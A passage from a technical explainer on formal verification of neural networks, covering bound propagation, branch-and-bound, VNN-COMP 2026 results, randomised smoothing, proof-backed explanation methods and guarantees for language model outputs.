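Network verification is that hard because a ReLU network can encode any logical formula. Take the condition "a or not b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A formula that joins many such conditions with "and" needs one unit for each. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes all these numbers 0, so a verifier that determines whether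 their sum is always above 0 also determines whether the formula can be true.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances are much easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 100 networks that encode random logical formulas of up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing tools settled all 100 within a time limit of about 100 seconds per network.

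### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex, the 2017 solver mentioned in the first section, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It treats a ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only if the corrections keep failing, so it can avoid checking most of the 2ⁿ combinations.

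Its test case, a prototype of the ACAS Xu system, has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left". One requirement forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original queries took days, and others never finished.

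The 2026 competition tested ten requirements on the same networks, for a total of 186 queries. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The fastest tools needed about two seconds for many proofs.

### Bounds on the output

Current tools avoid most of the case-by-case work by first computing limits that the output can't exceed. A small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows how:

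$$y = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

The requirement is that y is at most 1.5. *Interval bound propagation* carries a lowest and a highest value for each number through the network. Boetius and colleagues give the rule for a layer with weights W and constants b:

$$\underline z = \max(0,W)\,\underline x + \min(0,W)\,\overline x + b, \qquad \overline z = \max(0,W)\,\overline x + \min(0,W)\,\underline x + b$$

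A weighted sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its highest value and every input with a negative weight is at its lowest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit on the sum with 0.

| Range of x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | after ReLU | x₁ − x₂ | after ReLU | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
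| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first row does not settle whether the requirement holds. Its limit of 2 is correct, but the true maximum of y is 1. The first unit reaches 1 only at x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₂ = 0, and interval arithmetic does not account for both units using the same x₂. A tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown". Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 gives a limit of 1.5 on each half, which proves the requirement.

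*Linear bounds* keep more of the information that intervals lose. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Both units in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = x_1 + \tfrac12 \le 1.5$$

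The x₂ terms cancel, and the calculation proves the requirement without a split. When a unit enters the output with a negative weight, the calculation needs a lower line instead, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, uses gradient methods to adjust these slopes and get the tightest limit it can.

### Branch-and-bound and the price of completeness

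Most of the leading tools combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called *branch-and-bound*.

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation.
2. Compute limits on the output over the whole input domain.
3. If the limits satisfy the requirement, the proof is finished.
4. If not, split the domain in two, either by halving an input's range or by treating one ReLU unit as active in one branch and inactive in the other.
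5. Repeat for each branch until every branch has a proof, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few, as the aircraft networks do. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so tools usually split units instead.

The closer a requirement is to the true maximum, the more splitting is needed to prove it. With interval bounds and x₂ cut into k equal pieces, the limit on y is 1 + 1/k, so proving that y is at most 1.1 takes 10 pieces, and 1.01 takes 100. A network with five inputs that each needed 100 pieces would have 10¹⁰ boxes. The requirement that y is at most 1 is true, but no finite number of such pieces proves it.

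Splitting into cases by which units are active settles the question exactly. If both are active, y = 2x₁ − 1. If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and if only the second is, y = x₁ − x₂. If neither is, y = 0. In all four cases, y is at most 1. The number of cases can double with every unit, though, so even a complete verifier often reaches its time limit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* notes that people often relax the problem for this reason and compute only an enclosure of the output.

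A verifier returns only a yes or a no, but a series of queries can narrow down a network's lowest or highest output. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, find the lowest output by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie. The same method works for the highest value of y, which is known to lie between 0 and 2. The verifier returns a yes when asked whether y is always at most 1 and a no for 0.5, so after two queries the range is 0.5 to 1. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of about 0.002. Bassan and colleagues use proofs even for networks with a single input, because a plot of sampled outputs can miss a narrow dip.

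### What the tools could prove in 2026

An instance in the competition consists of one network, one requirement and one time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, up from 16 groups the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Every tool ran on one rented machine, usually with a single graphics processor, and the time limits of the instances in a group could add up to about six hours. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the groups.

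| Task | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 s |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 s |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 min on average |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 s |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
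| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 s |

Overall, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The sentence classifier makes up almost a third of all instances, and without it the share settled is 91%. These shares are weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose a group also choose its difficulty. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 groups, including the two sets of small photographs, from which it removed the images that a simple bound could already prove.

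The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved every requirement on it. But some of those requirements let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the units in one fixed case. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters, and more than a third of their instances remained unsettled.

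Splitting accounts for much of the best tools' performance. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It settled 1,551 instances and proved 544, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of that gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and didn't enter some groups. On a set of malware classifiers, it settled 149 of 150 instances, so simple bounds are sometimes enough.

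Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. *Certified training* includes the network's computed bounds in the objective that training optimizes. One network trained this way correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2% of the images correctly, and 35.5% can be proved to stay correct under changes of that size.

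Such figures are lower limits, because an instance that times out counts as unproved. A wider version of the first network has a proved share of 60.3%, but another 14.3% of its queries were still running after 1,000 seconds. Its true share is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

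### Transformers

A transformer's outputs are hard to bound because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. If a query is between 1 and 2 and a key is between −1 and 1, their product is between −2 and 2, and further multiplications widen such ranges quickly. A ReLU unit is exactly linear once a verification tool fixes whether its input is positive or negative, but a product or a softmax stays nonlinear however many cases the tool considers separately.

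The bounds can still be useful in very small models. The three-word loan application from the section on attention maps had values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the lender needed a weight of at least 0.5 on "defaulted" to be sure of declining. Suppose the attention score for "defaulted" is always at least 2 and the other two scores are always at most 1. The weight on "defaulted" is then at least e²/(e² + 2e) ≈ 0.576. The output is at most 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.576 ≈ 0.45, so the model declines every such application. In a real transformer, a verifier would first have to prove the limits on the scores.

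The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers simplified them for verification, for example by replacing one kind of normalisation with another. The requirement is that the class doesn't change when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. That isn't the share of all images on which the models are robust, because the proposers had already removed images for which an attack succeeded or the requirement was easy to prove.

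In the sentence-classification task, the proofs cover only the last step, not the language model. A transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network under test is a small classifier that reads 30 of them. For each sentence, the proposers generated paraphrases and misspellings and took the smallest box containing all the resulting sets of 30 numbers. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in that box, but a new paraphrase could fall outside it. The 662 violations are real failures of the classifier, but the points where they occur might not correspond to any sentence.

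The networks in the competition had at most 138 million parameters, while the language models whose attention Huang and Chan tested have 7 to 70 billion.

### Wrong results and proof certificates

In the competition, tools earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The judges penalised α,β-CROWN once, NeuralSAT 94 times and a new tool, Agate, 955 times. These counts do not separate false proofs from faulty or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples the tool wrote out.

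The judges can't check a claimed proof by running the network on an input, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer images, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may be that good, but a false proof was unlikely to be caught here because the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT also received 10 penalties elsewhere. Another entrant, SobolBox, reported that 204 requirements held and received only two penalties, although its developers say these results aren't proofs because the tool estimates the output's range from samples.

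Vibecheck took second place. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 instances without a penalty, which is a strong record but does not prove that the code is correct.

A *proof certificate* lets a much simpler program check the verifier's result, so users don't have to trust the verifier. The certificate lists the splits and gives a short piece of arithmetic for each branch. In the example network, the branch with both units active has y = 2x₁ − 1. If y were above 1.5, then 2x₁ would be above 2.5, but doubling the limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. The certificate only has to record the multiplier 2 for this branch. Omri Isac and colleagues added such certificates to the verifier Marabou in 2022.

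Certificates are difficult to produce because they can be very long. A counterexample is a single input, but a certificate may have to list every branch, and there can be exponentially many. Complexity theorists generally believe that some requirements that hold have no short proof. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal, so for now the competition's proofs depend on the tools' code being correct.

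### Rounding

To allow for rounding errors like those in the previous section, the competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the limits by up to a fixed tolerance. A true requirement can then be judged false. In the example network, y is at most 1 as long as x₁ is at most 1. With x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.0002, so a judge who tolerated the excess in x₁ would accept this input as a counterexample.

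Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its limits exactly, but its output may still miss its condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that misses by this little earns full points but can't refute another tool's proof. If one tool offered (1, 0.5), where y is exactly 1, as a violation of "y is at most 1", and another tool proved the requirement, both could therefore score. A few of the settled instances may be of this kind.

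Ladner and colleagues say that the new rule makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but that the verdicts still depend on the software that runs the network. A certificate doesn't remove this dependence if its arithmetic describes the network as computed without rounding. PyRAT's developers say that the bounds from their tool, another entrant, allow for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but those bounds apply to only one way of computing the network.

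### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a statistical guarantee and needs only the ability to run the network, so it works for networks of any size. It starts from a base classifier f and defines a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an input can move without changing g's answer. If the top class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change whose length (the square root of the summed squares) is less than

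$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier, one that gives the top class on one side of a flat boundary and another class everywhere else. Moving the input by a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half at d = R. If p is 0.84, R is about σ.

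Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. If f gives the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993, and R is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies that all agree, R is 3.81σ, so a hundred times more computation increases the radius by only about half. If the lower limit on p isn't above one half, the method certifies nothing.

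The 0.1% risk of error comes from the random noise and applies to each input separately, so a thousand certificates may include one false one on average. The certificate covers only g, so a company that deploys f has no guarantee. Deploying g means running the network many times for each decision. The network also has to cope with noise, which usually requires special training and lowers accuracy.

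Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for changes of length up to 0.5. That is well beyond what exact methods could do for ImageNet networks. The 0.5 limit applies to the total length of the change, so it isn't comparable with the per-pixel limits used in the competition. An image of the size VGG-16 reads has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, a total length of 0.5 allows each to change by about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

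A smoothed decision can be stable and still break a rule. Features coded 0 or 1 need a different kind of noise, such as random flips. If each feature of the applicant (1,1,1) flips with probability 1/4, the original lending model approves 66% of the copies, so the smoothed model also approves this applicant despite the open default. Two entrants in the competition, NNV and n2v, include another statistical method, conformal prediction, which a later section explains.

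### Whether small changes matter

Under most image requirements in the competition, small changes to the pixels must not change the class. Critics consider this a weak stand-in for safety. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that attackers in realistic settings rarely have to keep their changes too small to notice. Fog, a sticker on a sign or a different camera angle changes pixels by far more than 1/255 of their range. The requirement also compares the network's class for the changed image only with its class for the original, so a network that gives every image the same class always meets it.

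One reply is that robustness is a minimum standard. If a tiny change to a picture of a stop sign makes a network classify it as something else, the network has a fault whether or not an attacker would use it. On this view, a counterexample to robustness is more informative than a proof of it. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of them.

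Another reply is to prove robustness to more realistic changes. One group of instances covers movements of a camera in a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm. In another group, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof shows that the classifier reads them all correctly. This proof applies to real slanted handwriting only if the generated images resemble it, which no verifier checks.

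Verifiers can check requirements other than robustness. The aircraft requirements cover whole ranges of positions and speeds. In other instances, verifiers check whether a prediction of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction as its sensor readings change, or whether a safety condition holds in every state a controlled system can reach. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances of the last kind, proving six and refuting six.

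These requirements are close to what people mean by safety, but they depend on inputs with a physical meaning. The controlled systems have two to six state variables, and the aircraft networks have five inputs. An engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds. Nobody has a formula for which images show a stop sign, so people who verify image classifiers instead check the neighbourhoods of images that someone has already labelled.

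Even the aircraft proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond. Some tools, including CORA, can analyse a network together with the system it controls, but they need an accurate model of that system.

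## Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can check both requirements and explanations, as long as the explanation is a claim that could be false. For example, a set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if the output can't change while those features keep their values. Checking whether a given set is sufficient takes a single query to the verifier, but finding a sufficient set with no superfluous features takes more.

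### Freeing one feature at a time

The *deletion algorithm* starts with every feature fixed at its present value and goes through them in some order.

1. Free the next feature, so that it and all the features freed earlier can take any value in the input domain.
2. Ask the verifier whether the output can now change.
3. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.

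For the approved applicant (1,1,1), the algorithm takes three queries.

| Feature freed | Still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (income) | B = 1, C = 1 | yes, (0,1,1) scores 0 | keep A |
| B (collateral) | A = 1, C = 1 | yes, (1,0,1) scores 0 | keep B |
| C (default) | A = 1, B = 1 | no, the score is 2 or 3 | drop C |

One pass over the features is enough because a counterexample still holds after more features are freed. An input with n features therefore takes n queries. The result comes with a proof that the kept features guarantee the output, and a counterexample for each kept feature showing why it can't be freed.

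This explanation also shows that the model breaks the rule, because income and collateral guarantee approval whatever the value of C, even with an open default. In a model that obeys the rule, every sufficient reason for an approval must include C = 0.

Whether an explanation reveals the violation can depend on the order of the features. For the applicant (1,1,0), who has no default, the order A, B, C gives "collateral and no default", which looks harmless. Starting with C gives "income and collateral" again, because the first query then tests whether the model would also approve (1,1,1). An auditor who suspects that a model neglects a feature should free that feature first.

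The order in which features are freed can also affect the length of the explanation. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has an income, or who has both collateral and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, freeing the income first leads to "collateral and a guarantor", although "income" alone would have been enough. The algorithm guarantees that no feature can be dropped from its result, but not that the result is the shortest possible.

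### Nearby values and smaller networks

For images, most recent methods let a free pixel change only by up to a limit ε. A set S of pixels is then sufficient if

$$\forall \tilde{x}:\;\; \big(\tilde{x}_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in S,\;\; |\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin S\big) \Rightarrow \text{class}(\tilde{x}) = \text{class}(x)$$

Checking whether a set of pixels is a sufficient reason is a robustness query with those pixels held fixed. If the network is robust to changes of up to ε in every pixel at once, the empty set is a sufficient reason. That result is correct, but it doesn't identify what the network recognised in the picture. The size of an explanation therefore depends on ε and the network's robustness as well as on the picture.

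A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so the deletion algorithm needs 784 queries, each a hard problem for a large network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the work by running most queries on a smaller network, made by merging units that behave alike on the inputs in question. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that is certain to contain the original network's score. If the ranges prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, it is sufficient for the original network too.

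The paper illustrates this with a simplified network that has three inputs and two classes.

| Inputs held fixed | Hidden units | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| third | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| third | two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

When the ranges overlap, the algorithm runs the original network on the suspected counterexample. If the class really changes, the feature stays in the explanation. If it doesn't, the algorithm undoes some of the merging and repeats the query.

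The experiments compared this method with deletion on the full network and with the sampling methods Anchors and SIS, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The table gives averages over 100 images. Every explanation from either version of the deletion algorithm was sufficient.

| Dataset | Anchors: sufficient | Anchors: time | SIS: sufficient | SIS: time | Deletion, full network | Deletion, merged units |
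|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.6 s | 22% | 323 s | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 1.2 s | 0% | 554 s | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 17% | 0.1 s | 6% | 95 s | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, explanations averaged 204 pixels with merged units and 409 with the full network. Merging was faster, so it had freed more pixels when time ran out, but both versions reach the same set if allowed to finish. Stopping either one early is safe because the features still fixed at that point are always sufficient.

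The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which isn't meant to give a guarantee. It looks for features that keep the output the same in a large share of random samples, typically 95%, so a set can pass that test and still have counterexamples. Random sampling is also very bad at finding them. Suppose 100 free pixels can each move a score up or down by 1, and the class changes if the score falls by 50 or more. A verifier immediately finds the worst case, a fall of 100, while random changes produce a large enough fall only about once in 3.5 million samples.

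### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, many queries end in a timeout. A cautious algorithm then keeps the feature fixed, which preserves the guarantee but fills the explanation with features that may not matter. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose sorting the features into three groups instead:

- *invariants*, which can all change at once by up to ε without changing the class, according to a proof;
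- *counterfactuals*, for which the verifier found an input that changes the class;
- *unknowns*, for which it ran out of time.

Unknown features stay free during later queries. That makes counterexamples easier to find, because more of the image can change.

The FaVeX algorithm also saves time in three ways. It tries to free whole batches of features before testing them one at a time, reuses the case splits from the previous query, and starts each search for a counterexample where the last search ended. For a network with 100 ReLU units, these steps cut the average time per CIFAR-10 image from 468 seconds to 14. The explanations kept 204 features on average both with and without these steps.

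The next table shows results for two convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, one with about 25,000 ReLU units and the other with 230,000. Each query had a 60-second limit. The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

| Network and data | ε | Timeouts kept fixed: size | Time | Timeouts left free: counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time |
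|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 min | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| Larger, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 min | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 min | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

When features whose checks timed out were kept fixed, the verifier found no counterexamples, so every feature in those explanations was included because its check timed out. Leaving such features free produced hundreds of counterexamples in less than a third of the time.

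The proofs don't support De Palma and colleagues' description of the counterfactual features as "clearly decisive". Suppose the verifier times out on income for the applicant (1,1,1). Income becomes an unknown and stays free. When the verifier reaches the default, it searches for a refusal with only collateral fixed and finds (0,1,1). The default then counts as a counterfactual feature, although only income has changed.

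The same thing happens in De Palma and colleagues' example, a breast cancer classifier with nine inputs. The verifier proves that the eighth input can change together with the first five. Once the seventh, whose status is unknown, is also free to change, the verifier finds a counterexample and moves the eighth to the counterfactuals. Their definition requires a group of invariants to which no feature can be added, so this result doesn't seem to meet it. The proof about the invariants still holds, and the remaining features together are still a sufficient reason.

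### Proofs of "even if"

A *semifactual* explanation describes changes that would not alter the output. "Even if the default were cleared, the model would still approve" is a semifactual for (1,1,1), and the query that dropped C from the explanation already proves it.

Wang and colleagues prove such statements about one mistake at a time. In their example, a stop sign is most easily confused with "no passing", but reading it as a 60 km/h limit would be much more dangerous. The user of their tool, ViTaX, names the 60 km/h limit as the target class, t.

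1. Rank the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the correct class y and the target t.
2. Let the top-ranked pixels change by up to ε, hold all the others fixed and compute ranges for the scores of y and t.
3. If the lowest score of y is above the highest score of t, the claim is proved for those pixels.
4. Use binary search to find how far down the ranking the proof reaches.

In an example with 16 features, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8, succeeds for the top 4, fails for the top 6 and succeeds for the top 5. The explanation consists of those five features. Because each query halves the range, an image with 784 pixels needs about ten queries instead of 784.

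In this result, the listed features change while the rest stay fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient reason. The proof rules out only the target class, so the stop sign could still be classified as "no passing". A failed proof doesn't mean that the sixth feature can cause the mistake, because the score ranges of y and t can overlap even when y always scores higher. This happens, for example, if y scores between 3 and 5 and t always scores exactly one point less.

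The list also may not be the largest set of features that can safely change. The search considers only the top of the ranking, so it never tests whether skipping the sixth feature would let it include the seventh and eighth. Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on MNIST, traffic signs, handwritten letters and TaxiNet, a regression task. They report that it improved fidelity, which is a separate measure from the guarantee, by more than 30% over existing methods.

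### Proven limits on SHAP values

A SHAP value is a weighted sum of a feature's contributions to subsets of the other features, and for a neural network there are usually too many subsets to list. Boetius and colleagues use bound propagation to limit the contributions of a whole group of subsets at once. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, defines a group by features that every subset in it includes and features that every subset excludes. If it has decided on s features and included r of them, the group's total weight is

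$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

VeriSHAP calculates a lower limit on the SHAP value by multiplying each group's lowest possible contribution by the group's weight and adding up the results. It calculates an upper limit the same way from the highest possible contributions. If the limits are too far apart, it splits a group in two by deciding on one more feature.

Income's SHAP value for the decision on (1,1,1) takes two splits, assuming the tightest possible limits for each group.

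| Groups | Weight | Contribution of income | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four subsets | 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| without collateral | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| with collateral | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| without collateral | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| with collateral, without default | 1/6 | 1/4 | |
| with collateral and default | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The two subsets without collateral have the same contribution, so VeriSHAP never has to separate them. In a large network, this can save a great deal of work. For a linear model, every subset has the same contribution, so the limits meet before any split.

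To apply bound propagation, VeriSHAP represents a subset as a list m of 0s and 1s and feeds the network the mixture m·x + (1 − m)·z, where z is a background input. It then lets each entry of m take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds still hold for the real subsets, though they may be wider than necessary.

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small networks for tabular data, with 100 background records and a time limit of 600 seconds. The table gives median times over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

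| Dataset | Features | Listing all subsets | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit-card defaults | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

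The largest case computed exactly has 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million. The sonar result took only 13 seconds, but its limits of plus or minus 10% may be too wide to show whether most values are positive or negative, because if 60 features share an output, the average share is under 2%. In a separate run on one sonar input, the limits narrowed to about 1.1% after 400 seconds.

VeriSHAP couldn't compute tight limits for three other datasets, which cover hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news. The number of inputs or hidden units doesn't explain these failures, since the hepatitis network has 28 inputs and 16 hidden units, while the sonar network, where VeriSHAP succeeded, has 60 and 64.

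VeriSHAP did much better on one image, an MNIST picture of a 2 that Boetius and colleagues divided into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. They explained the network's score for the digit 4. There are 2⁶⁴ subsets of patches, more than 10¹⁹, but VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because large numbers of subsets gave the same score. Using an all-black image as the background probably helped, because a patch that is already black looks the same whether it counts as present or absent.

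Exact values also let researchers test SHAP estimators on neural networks instead of trees. LeverageSHAP beat KernelSHAP on neural networks too, while TreeMSR, which relies on tree models, varied widely between datasets. A single estimator run is much faster than VeriSHAP but gives no measure of its error. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times on the mushroom data to measure its spread took 346 seconds, nearly 14 times as long as computing the exact values.

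VeriSHAP proves the SHAP value for a given network, input and background. It would certify the toy default's value of −1/6 even though the default is irrelevant to that approval. Boetius and colleagues say they don't aim to defend SHAP's foundations.

### Long, ambiguous and expensive

For the larger of De Palma and colleagues' convolutional networks, the explanation of a handwritten digit contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average, which is too many to tell a reader much. Allowing only smaller changes would shorten the explanation, but the guarantee would then cover fewer images.

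Another way to shorten explanations is to accept features that preserve the output with a high probability instead of always. With all eight applicants equally common, income alone is a 75% reason for approving (1,1,1), because the model approves three of the four applicants who have an income. But the deletion algorithm no longer works reliably, because fixing another feature can lower the probability, although it can never break a proof. If the lender asks for at least 70%, the algorithm keeps income, because collateral and a default together give only 50%, and it keeps collateral for the same reason. It then drops the default and returns "income and collateral", although either feature alone would meet the threshold. The probability also depends on how common each kind of applicant is, which doesn't affect a proof of sufficiency.

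Ignoring frequency also causes a problem, because a sufficient reason has to hold even for combinations of inputs that may never occur. Suppose everyone with collateral and a default has an income, so that (0,1,1) doesn't exist. Collateral alone then guarantees approval, and income was in the explanation only because of that one impossible applicant. Removing such cases from the input domain gives shorter explanations, but the proof then no longer covers them, as with Kumar's requirements. For images, limiting changes to ε still allows improbable inputs, since most combinations of small pixel changes look like noise that no camera would produce.

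The choice between several valid explanations is harder to defend against. In De Palma and colleagues' tests on traffic signs with the 100-unit network, explanations carrying the same guarantee averaged 852 features when the pixels were ordered by an older method and 287 when they were ordered by the team's own method.

The order in which features are freed can also hide the model's use of one of them. The second lender from the section on attributions judges men by their collateral and women by their income. For a man who has both, freeing sex first gives the explanation "collateral and income", which has a valid proof but doesn't mention sex. Freeing income first gives "sex and collateral". A lender that wanted to hide its use of sex would choose the first order, so an auditor should choose the order or ask for several explanations.

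De Palma and colleagues put the computing time for such an explanation at roughly an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters that were trained to be verifiable. They note that these networks are small by the standards of real applications. Faster verifiers will shorten this time, but using a simpler model can shorten it more. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* lists earlier methods for decision trees, linear models, tree ensembles and monotone classifiers.

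Explanations can be much easier to prove when the model is monotone. The lending model is monotone, so each query about an approval takes a single run, with every free feature set to its least favourable value. Three runs therefore produce a proven explanation for (1,1,1), and a monotone model with 784 features would need 784 runs and no verifier. Requiring monotonicity may reduce accuracy, as it did for Kumar's constrained earthquake models.

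## Guarantees for the outputs of language models

Proving something about every prompt is hard because language models are far larger than the networks in the last two sections and because prompts vary so widely. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs if they lie in a small box, but a prompt can contain any words in any order, and bounds wide enough to include all prompts would be too loose to prove much.

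Even a perfect verifier could not prove some requirements, because they are false. A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token at random, using probabilities from a softmax, which are never exactly 0. Unless the software around the model removes unlikely tokens, the model can in principle produce any text, so "the model never writes X" is false for every X. Other requirements, such as truthfulness, have no formal statement. Proving that a model is truthful would require a formula that determines whether any sentence is true in any context.

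Checking a single output is often feasible. Suppose a program passes on the model's output only if a checker accepts it, and otherwise returns nothing (∅). If the checker is sound, the combined system g satisfies

$$\forall x:\; g(x) = \varnothing \;\lor\; P(x, g(x))$$

This claim covers every prompt, but proving it means verifying the checker, which can be a small program, rather than the model. A bad model only makes the system more likely to return nothing. The hard part becomes making sure that the condition P expresses what people want from the output.

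### Constrained decoding

The weakest useful condition concerns only the form of the output. A *grammar* is a set of rules that defines which texts are allowed, such as the rules for valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. At each step, *grammar-constrained decoding* sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to an allowed text to 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Every finished output therefore fits the grammar, but an output cut off by the length limit may not.

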